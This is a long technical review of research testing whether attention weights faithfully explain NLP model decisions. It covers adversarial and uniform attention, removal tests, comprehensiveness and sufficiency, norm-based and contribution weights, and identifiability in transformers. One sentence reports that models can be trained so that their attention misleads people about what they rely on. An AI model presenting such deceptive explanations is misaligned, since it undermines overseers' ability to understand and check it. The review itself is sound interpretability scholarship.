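Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed that if attention is a faithful explanation, it should be necessary for good performance, and its weights should also work in a model that reads words without their context. They added that attention may be a poor explanation if trained models can have very different attention weights while making similar predictions. They tested these conditions with recurrent models like Jain and Wallace's, on the datasets with two labels.

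They retrained each model with its attention weights fixed at uniform values, so that every hidden state counted equally. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
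| SST film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention added little on the last three datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two from their later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. This makes Jain and Wallace's results on those two datasets a poor basis for rejecting attention in general. But an easy task doesn't make a heatmap from one of these models a better explanation for the person who sees it.

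Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting parameters, to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. On SST, the weights stayed close to those of the original model, so ordinary variation can't account for very different adversarial weights there. For negative diabetes cases, the weights varied a lot between models, which makes the adversarial results less surprising. This variation is also a problem for anyone using the weights to explain a negative diagnosis, because unless the eight models reached their decisions in different ways, at most a few of their heatmaps could be right.

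**Guiding a simpler model.** In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the recurrent encoder with a layer that processes each word separately, and trained this simpler model with attention weights from several sources. If the recurrent model's weights identified useful words, they should help a model that processes words without context. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores, including those with weights from the adversary they trained for the fourth test.

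| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. With the recurrent model's weights, it also outperformed the recurrent model with uniform attention on all four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model.

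This is good evidence that the weights are useful for the task, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. A word can help predict the label even if the recurrent model didn't use it to make its decision. The weights may also help by bringing in context, because the recurrent model computed them after reading the whole text.

**A trained adversary.** For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to imitate the original model's predictions while attending differently. For each text, it minimised

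TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a stands for the adversary, b for the original model, and λ sets how much the training rewards different weights. This adversary has one set of parameters for the whole dataset and must compute its own weights for each text, including texts outside its training data. It therefore meets the objection that no model would produce the adversarial weights.

The next table shows the adversaries with the highest F1 among those with an average divergence of at least 0.4.

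| Dataset | Original F1 | Adversary's F1 | Change in prediction (TVD) | Difference in weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These adversaries perform about as well as the original models, with considerably different attention weights. More extreme weights usually made the results worse. On the diabetes data, raising the divergence to 0.646 increased the average change in prediction to 0.051 and reduced F1 to 0.690. On SST, however, the divergence could rise above 0.6 with almost no such effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they say that Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text made it look considerably easier than it is. In the review with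 the "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

### What the trained adversaries establish

The simpler model did poorly with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets, and on SST and IMDB it did worse than with uniform weights. Anaemia was the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the dataset's large share of positive cases and partly to the tendency of such cases to contain only a few telling words, which made helpful weights hard to replace. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the original weights on Anaemia.

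Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore conclude that ordinary training produces weights with some information about which words matter, and that adversarial weights mostly lack it. The ordinarily trained weights better describe the relationship between the words and the label, even if both sets lead to the same predictions.

But the same results also support Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, the adversary that scored 0.700 as a guide had an F1 of 0.905 when it classified the reviews itself. It could evidently make good decisions while attending to positions whose words were little use on their own, presumably because its encoder had moved the evidence into the hidden states at those positions. High accuracy in a recurrent model therefore does not guarantee that its attention points to the right words.

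Neither side has shown whether the original model's weights were faithful. Jain and Wallace tested the original model, but with weights that it might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary produces its own weights, but it is a different model with a different encoder, and it may rely on different information. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the existence of these adversaries should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model links inputs to outputs. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim that the original weights were wrong.

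The results matter more if someone has a reason to make a model look better than it is. According to Bastings and Filippova's summary, Pruthi and colleagues found that models can be trained so that their attention misleads people about what the models rely on.

### Tasks that need attention

Most of this evidence comes from classifying single texts. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argue that attention weights reflect a model's reasoning only in tasks such as question answering or translation, where the weight on a hidden state also depends on something else, such as the question or the words translated so far. When the input is one text, the weight depends only on that hidden state and on fixed learned parameters, apart from the division that makes the weights sum to one. Vashishth and colleagues compare attention in this case to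 a gate, a component that controls how much of each item passes through.

The comparison with a gate doesn't establish this by itself, because a gate that let one word through and blocked the rest would be an excellent guide to the decision. The experiments are more useful. Vashishth and colleagues replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, either during both training and testing or only during testing, and also shuffled the learned weights during testing. The table shows the changes for models with additive attention. The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for translation, where they are BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

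| Task | Score with learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

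For single texts, models trained with uniform weights scored at most one point lower on these datasets than models trained with learned weights. But when Vashishth and colleagues took a model trained with learned weights and made its weights uniform after training, it lost 6.3 points on IMDB and Yelp. These models relied on their weights to some extent, although other models could do the task without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-weights test therefore shows whether a task needs attention, not whether a particular model uses it.

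The losses on sentence pairs and questions are much larger, but the design of the models makes the losses hard to interpret. In the SNLI model, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence affects the output only through the weights. Making the weights uniform removes the second sentence's effect, and no model can tell whether one sentence entails another after seeing only one of them. Accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This proves that the weights matter to the output, but not that a highly weighted word is the one the decision depended on. In Jain and Wallace's experiment, some of the weakest correlations between attention and other importance scores were on CNN questions, even though that task clearly requires attention.

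Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge 200 examples each from IMDB and bAbI, half with the original weights and half with shuffled ones. The judges decided whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, they judged these words relevant in 84% of the IMDB examples and 98.5% of the bAbI examples. Shuffling made most of the top-weighted words irrelevant in both tasks, but accuracy fell only from 91% to 84% on IMDB, compared with 98% to 24% on bAbI.

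The judges' answers measure plausibility, so they can't establish faithfulness. For IMDB, most of the heatmaps looked sensible even though the predictions hardly depended on the weights, which shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. For bAbI, the weights looked sensible and the predictions did depend on them, which makes a faithful explanation more likely but doesn't confirm it.

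When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in models based on self-attention, performance fell substantially on single texts as well, so the contrast between kinds of task does not extend to transformers. Shuffling disrupts how these models build their hidden states. Jain and Wallace's finding that shuffling makes little difference may therefore have little bearing on transformers. However, a large effect from shuffling many layers at once doesn't show that any one set of weights explains a decision.

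### Is setting the weights by hand a valid causal test?

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) approach the dispute using James Woodward's interventionist account from the philosophy of science. On this account, a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. To find this out, one has to change a possible cause and observe the result. The change must be surgical, meaning that the other relevant variables stay constant, so that they can't be responsible for the result.

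Grimsley and colleagues argue that it is impossible to change attention weights while holding everything else constant, because the layers before attention determine both the weights and the vectors being averaged. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot provide a causal explanation of a model's behaviour. In their view, Jain and Wallace reached the right conclusion using an invalid test. They also point out that strange-looking adversarial weights might reveal a genuine causal relationship, since a true explanation can be counterintuitive. They recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations instead, such as ones based on mathematical structure.

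Their argument is too strong as applied to the shuffling test. Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once, kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. In their network, the weights affect the output only through the weighted average of the hidden states, so the test seems to isolate the weights' effect as well as any intervention could. It is a valid measure of how much the output depends on the weights when the hidden states stay the same. It would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of how much the output depends on the words, because changing a word would change the hidden states too.

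Recent work still treats changes of this kind as causal tests. Rašajski et al. (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, work on images of faces and replace the learned weights a with random weights ã. They define the direct causal effect of attention as the difference between the two outputs:

Ŷ(x, a) − Ŷ(x, ã)

They then add a term to the training objective that rewards the model when this difference leads to the correct label. This should discourage hidden states that all score almost the same, because the weights would then have no effect to reward. But a face region with a high weight may still not be the source of the evidence, because its vector may contain information from elsewhere in the image.

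## Does removing the most attended input change the decision?

Shuffling and adversarial attention change all the weights at once. A simpler test, the removal test, is to remove the item with the highest attention weight, or the top few, and measure how much the output changes. If the model relied on those items, removing them should change the output more than removing other items would. Unlike leave-one-out, which removes every word in turn, this test uses the attention weights to choose what to remove.

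### Removing one item

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran this test on 24 text classifiers. The models assigned questions from Yahoo Answers to one of ten topics, or predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews on five- or ten-point scales. Half the models had two levels of attention, which averaged words into sentence vectors and then sentence vectors into a document vector. The other half had a single attention step over all the words. Each design came in three versions, with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes in only the nearest words or sentences, or no encoder.

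For each text, Serrano and Smith ran the encoder as usual and set one weight in the final attention step to zero. They then divided the remaining weights by their sum, so that they again added up to one, and passed the new average to the final layer. For example, if three items have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of 10, 20 and 30, removing the first raises the other weights to 0.73 and 0.27 and moves the average from 14.2 to 22.7. Without the rescaling, the average would fall to 7.5. Averages that shrink towards zero in this way never occur in training, so the model's response to them would be little evidence of its normal behaviour.

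If the removed item has weight α and value v, and c is the original average, the average changes by

c′ − c = [α/(1 − α)] (c − v)

The effect of removing an item depends on both its weight and how much its value differs from the average of the rest. Removing an item with a weight of 0.67 changes nothing if its value equals that average.

This test removes a hidden state, and the remaining hidden states may still carry information from the word at that position. Serrano and Smith call the test the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet, because it does not account for anything the encoder has done.

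One study compared the effect of removing the item with the highest attention weight to the effect of removing another item chosen at random. In the vast majority of texts, removing the top item changed the output probabilities more. The exceptions were mostly texts in which the two weights were nearly equal. This is evidence in favour of attention weights as explanations, but the differences in effect were often tiny, even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4.

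The next table shows how often the predicted label changed in the two-level models with recurrent encoders, as a percentage of the test texts.

| Dataset | Only removing the top item changed the label | Both removals did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

In the remaining 1 to 3% of texts, only the random removal changed the label. So removing the top item was much more likely to change the label than removing a random one, but it still left the label unchanged in about nine texts out of ten. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models typically average over ten or fewer sentences.

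One likely reason is that a text often repeats the same evidence. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to reveal its topic. An input can also contribute heavily to a decision without its removal changing the label. Suppose a two-label model gives three sentences weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their scores are 3, 2 and 2, where a positive score favours the label "positive". The weighted average is 2.6, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.93. Without the top sentence, the average is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The label stays the same, although the top sentence supplied 1.8 of the original 2.6.

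### Removing items until the label changes

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the label changed. If attention ranks items well, a few removals should be enough. Ideally, one would compare the number of removals with the smallest set that changes the label, but finding that set means trying every combination. They instead compared attention with three other rankings:

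- a random order
- the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, from highest to lowest
- the product of that gradient and the attention weight.

In the 16 models with encoders, removing inputs by attention ranking often changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, but it was clearly less effective than using the gradient ranking. In ten of these models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. The product ranking was often slightly better still.

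Attention did better when only the first removal counted. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the highest attention weight changed the label more often than removing the item with the highest gradient. This makes sense because an item with a high gradient can have hardly any weight to remove. In every model, removing the item with the highest product of weight and gradient changed the label more often than removing the item with the highest weight.

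The encoder again made a large difference. Models with a single attention step and a recurrent encoder often kept their label until most of the words had been removed, even though in many cases they averaged over hundreds of words. The label changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, and sooner still with no encoder. In the Amazon model without an encoder, between 0.5% and 12.4% of reviews, depending on the ranking, needed more than half of their words removed before the label changed. In models of this kind, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. A recurrent encoder evidently copies the evidence into many hidden states, so enough remains when a few of them are removed. Jain and Wallace's correlations were consistent with this.

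Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and fails as a ranking of what a decision depended on. Their evidence is strong for the recurrent models. However, the gradient ranking puts items that support the predicted label first, while attention also gives high ranks to items that count against that label. Removing those items makes the model more certain, which probably accounts for some of attention's disadvantage.

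### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, extended the removal test to sets of words and replaced the change of label with a graded measure. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. To score an explanation r, which is a set of words from the input x, one takes the probability p of the label that the model originally predicted and computes

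comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a review is negative. If its confidence falls to 60% without the highlighted words, their comprehensiveness is 0.30. If the model is 85% sure when it reads only those words, their sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

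The tested model ran text through BERT, a widely used transformer, then through a recurrent network and an additive attention step. The table gives comprehensiveness on five datasets.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
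| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Outside film reviews, removing the most attended words lowered the model's confidence little more than removing random words did. Results were no more favourable to attention on sufficiency, which measures how much confidence drops when the model sees only the selected words, so lower scores are better. On film reviews, the top words by attention scored 0.097 against 0.330 for random words, but on FEVER the two scores were equal, and on e-SNLI attention did worse than random (0.583 against 0.487).

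LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it computes its scores by hiding words and measuring how the prediction changes, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. That advantage doesn't explain why attention is so close to random. On five of the seven datasets, attention agreed better than LIME with the passages people marked, but its comprehensiveness was lower on all seven. Someone who judged the two methods by how sensible their highlights looked would often have preferred attention, even though it was less faithful.

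Deleting the most attended sentences can leave a prediction unchanged, even when those sentences alone are enough to reproduce it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (December 2025) tests a model that reads a legal case and predicts which laws apply. The model has three attention heads for each law, and it explains a prediction with the sentence that each head attended to most, so with at most three sentences. For Indian cases, deleting these sentences removed the law from the predictions 43.0% of the time, and the sentences alone reproduced the prediction 70.9% of the time. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the figures were 12.2% and 90.2%.

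The researchers suggest that the European cases are long and repetitive. The model encodes each sentence separately, which supports this, because the remaining sentences can't have absorbed information from the deleted ones. But the study did not repeat the test with randomly chosen sentences, so some of the 90.2% may come from predictions that almost any few sentences from the case would have produced.

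### Items that count against the decision

Lopardo and colleagues' formulas showed that attention weights leave out the direction of an item's effect. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Yelp review that mentions "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified the review as negative. Both phrases had positive attention weights, so a reader who takes highlighted words as the reasons for the decision would conclude that good service counted against the restaurant.

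Their faithfulness violation test measures how often this kind of error affects the top item. Let x* be the item with the largest score w(x*), ignoring signs, and ŷ the predicted label. Removing x* changes the model's confidence in that label by

ΔC = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without x*)_ŷ

A violation occurs when w(x*) · ΔC is negative, meaning that the score has the wrong sign. Since attention weights are never negative, a violation occurs for attention whenever removing the most attended item increases the model's confidence.

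Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine attribution methods on nine datasets and averaged the results over three ways of removing an item. The table gives the share of violations for some of the methods. The simpler models combine an attention step with recurrent networks, convolutional networks, or image features. The transformers are VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images.

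| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, combined over all layers | – | 21.2% |

In the transformers that Liu and colleagues tested, the most attended item was barely more likely than a random one to have the effect a reader would expect. They used the last layer's attention for the plain weights. Multiplying the weights by their gradients helped a great deal in both kinds of model. Other measures would not have revealed the problem. Sufficiency scores, for example, were about the same for explanations with and without violations.

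The test has no minimum effect size, so if removing the top item raises the model's confidence from 0.900 to 0.901, that counts as a full violation. Some violations may therefore come from items that hardly matter in either direction. That would still be a failure of attention, but a different one from getting the sign of an item's effect wrong.

A comparison by Liu and colleagues also indicates that attention weights fail partly because they have no sign and partly because they rank the wrong item first. On Yelp, the violation rate was 31% for attention weights and 2% for the weights multiplied by their gradients. It was 16% when they used only the gradient's sign and 15% when they used only its size. Scores based on size cannot be negative either, so about half of the improvement came from ranking a different item first, without any information about direction.

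### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these tests assume that a model's response to an incomplete input shows how it used the complete one. But a model trained on whole sentences may never have seen one with half its words missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, report an objection by Hooker and colleagues that when performance drops after a deletion, it is hard to tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop.

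Hase and colleagues think this objection needs refining. In any one trained model, the deletion certainly caused the drop, but the size of the drop partly reflects things that nobody wants an explanation to reflect. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. The model has never learned what to predict for a mask on its own, so its prediction, and therefore the importance score, will depend largely on its random starting parameters and other training settings.

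Researchers compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They removed the same randomly chosen words with each method and measured how much accuracy fell, so any difference came from the method. Replacing words with the mask token, or blocking the model from attending to them, reduced accuracy the least. On film reviews, replacing word vectors with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it sounds like the most natural option.

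Their remedy is to include incomplete inputs in training, by adding a copy of every training text with most of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. Models trained this way lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average, and kept up to 22.9 points more accuracy than ordinary models when words were missing. The choice of removal method hardly mattered for these models.

The explanation scores changed too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations fell from 0.52 for ordinary models to 0.36 for the specially trained ones. A large part of a good score can therefore come from the model handling text with missing words poorly. But this remedy has to be in place before training, and the new model may not rely on the same words as the old one, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision by a model already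 in use.

Hooker and colleagues' own solution was to delete the supposedly important inputs from the training data and retrain the model. Hase and colleagues point out that this evaluates large sets of explanations together, so it can't assess an explanation of a single decision. Serrano and Smith's method largely avoids strange inputs, because the model reads the whole text and the final layer still receives a weighted average of real hidden states. But this also means the method can't isolate the effect of a word.

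### Redundant causes

Suppose a game-playing agent will enter a dark room if it has a lit lamp or a lit torch, and its knowledge graph records that it has both. Deleting either fact alone doesn't change the decision, although both support it. The same happens with leave-one-out on a text that repeats its evidence.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the term is normally used for causes that "fail to be necessary for the effects they contribute to". In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, where either rock alone would have broken the bottle.

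In preemption, a related case, one cause acts and keeps another from acting. Mueller cites attention heads in language models that take over when researchers disable another head. Serrano and Smith's rescaling could produce a similar effect. If the agent gives the lamp a weight of 0.9 and the torch 0.1, removing the lamp raises the torch's weight to 1. The agent still enters the room, though it had relied almost entirely on the lamp.

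An unchanged decision is therefore weak evidence that an attended item didn't matter, but better evidence that the model didn't *need* it. This problem affects the comparison with other rankings less, because that comparison involves removing many items. Changing the decision still took more removals when items were ranked by attention than when they were ranked by gradient.

One remedy is to remove items in combination. Deleting the lamp and the torch together keeps the agent out of the room. But a graph with ten facts has 1,023 possible sets to remove, and one with twenty has more than a million. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one item at a time to the set. This may fail here, because removing either fact alone has no effect that could guide the search's first step. Hase and colleagues instead start from ten random sets of words and keep any change that improves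 the score. On BoolQ, with ordinary models, their search found sets with an average comprehensiveness of 0.73, compared with 0.52 for LIME.

Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them. One could give the agent a graph with no source of light, add the lit lamp, and see whether the agent enters. If it does, the lamp is enough to produce that action. But adding the torch instead would give the same result, even if the agent had attended only to the lamp in the original game. This test can therefore show that a fact is able to produce the action, but not that it did so in a particular game.

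Perfect redundancy may be rare. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. Suppose the agent's score for entering is −1 without light, and the lamp and the torch each add 3. The probability of entering is then 0.99 with both, 0.88 with one and 0.27 with neither. Removing either fact lowers the probability by 0.11, which comprehensiveness would detect but a test based on changed decisions would not.

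## Why a large attention weight can mean a small contribution

Removing a heavily weighted item may leave a decision unchanged because other items carry the same evidence. Another possible reason is that the item added very little, since its contribution depends on both the weight and the vector the weight multiplies.

### The size and direction of the value vector

An item's contribution to the output of an attention step is its weight times its value vector, αᵢvᵢ. Suppose three items have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of 0.1, 2 and 0. Their contributions are 0.067, 0.48 and 0, so the second item contributes about seven times as much as the first, even though the first has the largest weight.

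| Item | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 12% |
| B | 0.24 | 2 | 0.480 | 88% |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A heatmap would highlight A, but B supplies about 88% of the output. Any attention step can produce this mismatch, including the single one in a small recurrent classifier, because the formula doesn't force the values to be the same size.

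Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the mismatch in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each head transforms a position's vector x with learned matrices before adding it to the output. They therefore wrote the contribution as αf(x), where

f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

and measured its length, or norm, ‖αf(x)‖. They call this norm-based analysis.

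"Attention is Not Only a Weight" tested BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. BERT gave large weights to commas, full stops and the separator, a marker that ends each passage. Measured by the norms of the weighted vectors, these tokens contributed little, because their vectors f(x) were short. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for separators, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its average. So the weights greatly overstated the contribution of a few special tokens, but were a fair but noisy guide for most words.

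BERT also gave common words shorter vectors without giving them much lower attention weights. The correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between its rarity and its attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues used attention weights and norms to match words between the two languages in a German-to-English translation model. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. The test compared these matches with alignments made by people, so it cannot establish faithfulness. The better reason to prefer norms is that they include a factor in the calculation that the weights omit.

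Norms still don't measure direction. Suppose two items each have a weight of 0.5, and their values are 3 and −1. Their contributions are 1.5 and −0.5, and the output is 1. The norms are 1.5 and 0.5, so they don't show that one item partly cancelled the other.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the measure. If o is the output of the attention step and vⱼ is an item's value after the head's learned transformations, the item's contribution weight is

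cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Contribution weights sum to one, like attention weights, but they can be negative, as in the last example, where they are 1.5 and −0.5. In a layer with several heads, o is the heads' combined output, so the tokens in a head that adds little to the layer all get small contribution weights.

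They tested the measure on four language models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked tokens (words or pieces of words) in school maths problems and web pages, then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer. They measured the effect as the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. They compared contribution weights with plain attention weights and with two measures based on the length of the value vector.

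Contribution weights best identified both the tokens whose removal did the most damage and those whose removal did the least. Adding direction improved the results more than adding length. On benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy with more tokens removed when contribution weights were used to choose them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone present these results mainly as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

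They also measured how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor could explain in LLaMA-3.1-8B. A value of 1 would mean that the factor explained all the variation.

| Factors used | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

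Even without the first token, which is a special case, attention weights explain less than half of the variation. The table doesn't test whether contribution weights are faithful, because they are by definition the product of these factors. The removals provide the evidence for their faithfulness.

A contribution weight also describes only one attention step. An item may supply most of a layer's output in a direction that later layers don't use. Lopardo and colleagues avoided this problem in their one-layer classifier by multiplying each value vector by the final layer's weights, but a deep network has no single set of weights that can be used this way.

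### Hidden states that mix several words

The example with A, B and C treats the items as separate, but a hidden state usually contains information from several words. Let mₜᵢ be the share of hidden state t that comes from word i. If the value vectors are otherwise similar, word i's share of the average is

α₁m₁ᵢ + α₂m₂ᵢ + … + αₙmₙᵢ

Suppose each of three hidden states takes 40% of its content from its own word and 30% from each of the other two. With attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the three words supply 37%, 32% and 31% of the weighted average. The largest weight is more than seven times the smallest, but the words contribute almost equally.

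Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated such shares in BERT. They measured how sharply a hidden state e responds to a small change in each word's input vector x, and divided by the total for all the words:

share of word i = ‖∂e/∂xᵢ‖ / (‖∂e/∂x₁‖ + … + ‖∂e/∂xₙ‖)

The word at the same position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still about six times what each token would have if the shares were equal. But in the last two layers, a different word had the largest share at 30% of positions.

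A learned linear transformation could still recover the original word from 93% of the hidden states in the last layer. It is therefore natural to label each position with its word, as heatmaps do, even though a word can be recognisable in a vector that consists mostly of other information. Most of that information came from nearby words, so a highlight may still point to the right part of a sentence.

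A model with a recurrent encoder has only one attention step, and this mixing affects it. In a transformer, the problem starts in the second layer and grows with depth.

### Different weights with exactly the same output

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that, for a long enough text, different weights can produce exactly the same output from a head. The rest of the network then receives the same input and makes the same prediction.

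Let δᵢ be the change in the weight of item i. The output stays the same if the changes cancel out in the average:

δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + … + δₙvₙ = 0

The new weights must also sum to one, which requires

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ = 0

If each value vector has d entries, changes to the n attention weights must satisfy d equations to leave the output the same, and one more to keep the weights' sum at 1. When n is greater than d + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, so some nonzero changes satisfy them all. Any multiple of these changes also satisfies the equations, and because softmax weights are always above zero, a small enough multiple keeps them all positive. Infinitely many valid sets of weights therefore give the same output, and the weights can vary in at least n − d − 1 independent ways.

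In BERT-base, d is 64, so this applies to every text of more than 65 tokens. At 512 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 447 independent ways without changing the output. In general, the weights can vary like this exactly when the value vectors, each given an extra entry of 1, are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one of them is a combination of the others. This is always true if the text is long enough, but it can also be true of a short text. For instance, if two tokens have the same value vector, weight can move between them freely.

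The items with values of 0.1, 2 and 0 have n = 3 and d = 1, so their weights can vary in one way without changing the output. Moving almost all of A's weight to C, and slightly increasing B's, gives weights of about 0, 0.27 and 0.73 and keeps the output at 0.547. C now has the largest weight but contributes nothing. B's weight stays between 0.23 and 0.28 in every valid set of weights that gives this output, so the uncertainty is mainly in the weights of the items that hardly contribute.

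Brunner and colleagues propose *effective attention*, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. It is identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and correlates less with it as texts get longer. With effective attention, the large weights on separators in BERT's middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the norm-based analysis. Some effective weights may be negative, so they can't be read as proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers another correction, which gives a unique set of weights that are positive and sum to one.

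*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a network computes its weights. The weights must come from queries and keys, so an attention head may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights. The range it can produce depends heavily on the number of dimensions in the key vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected that Jain and Wallace chose weights that a trained model might never produce.

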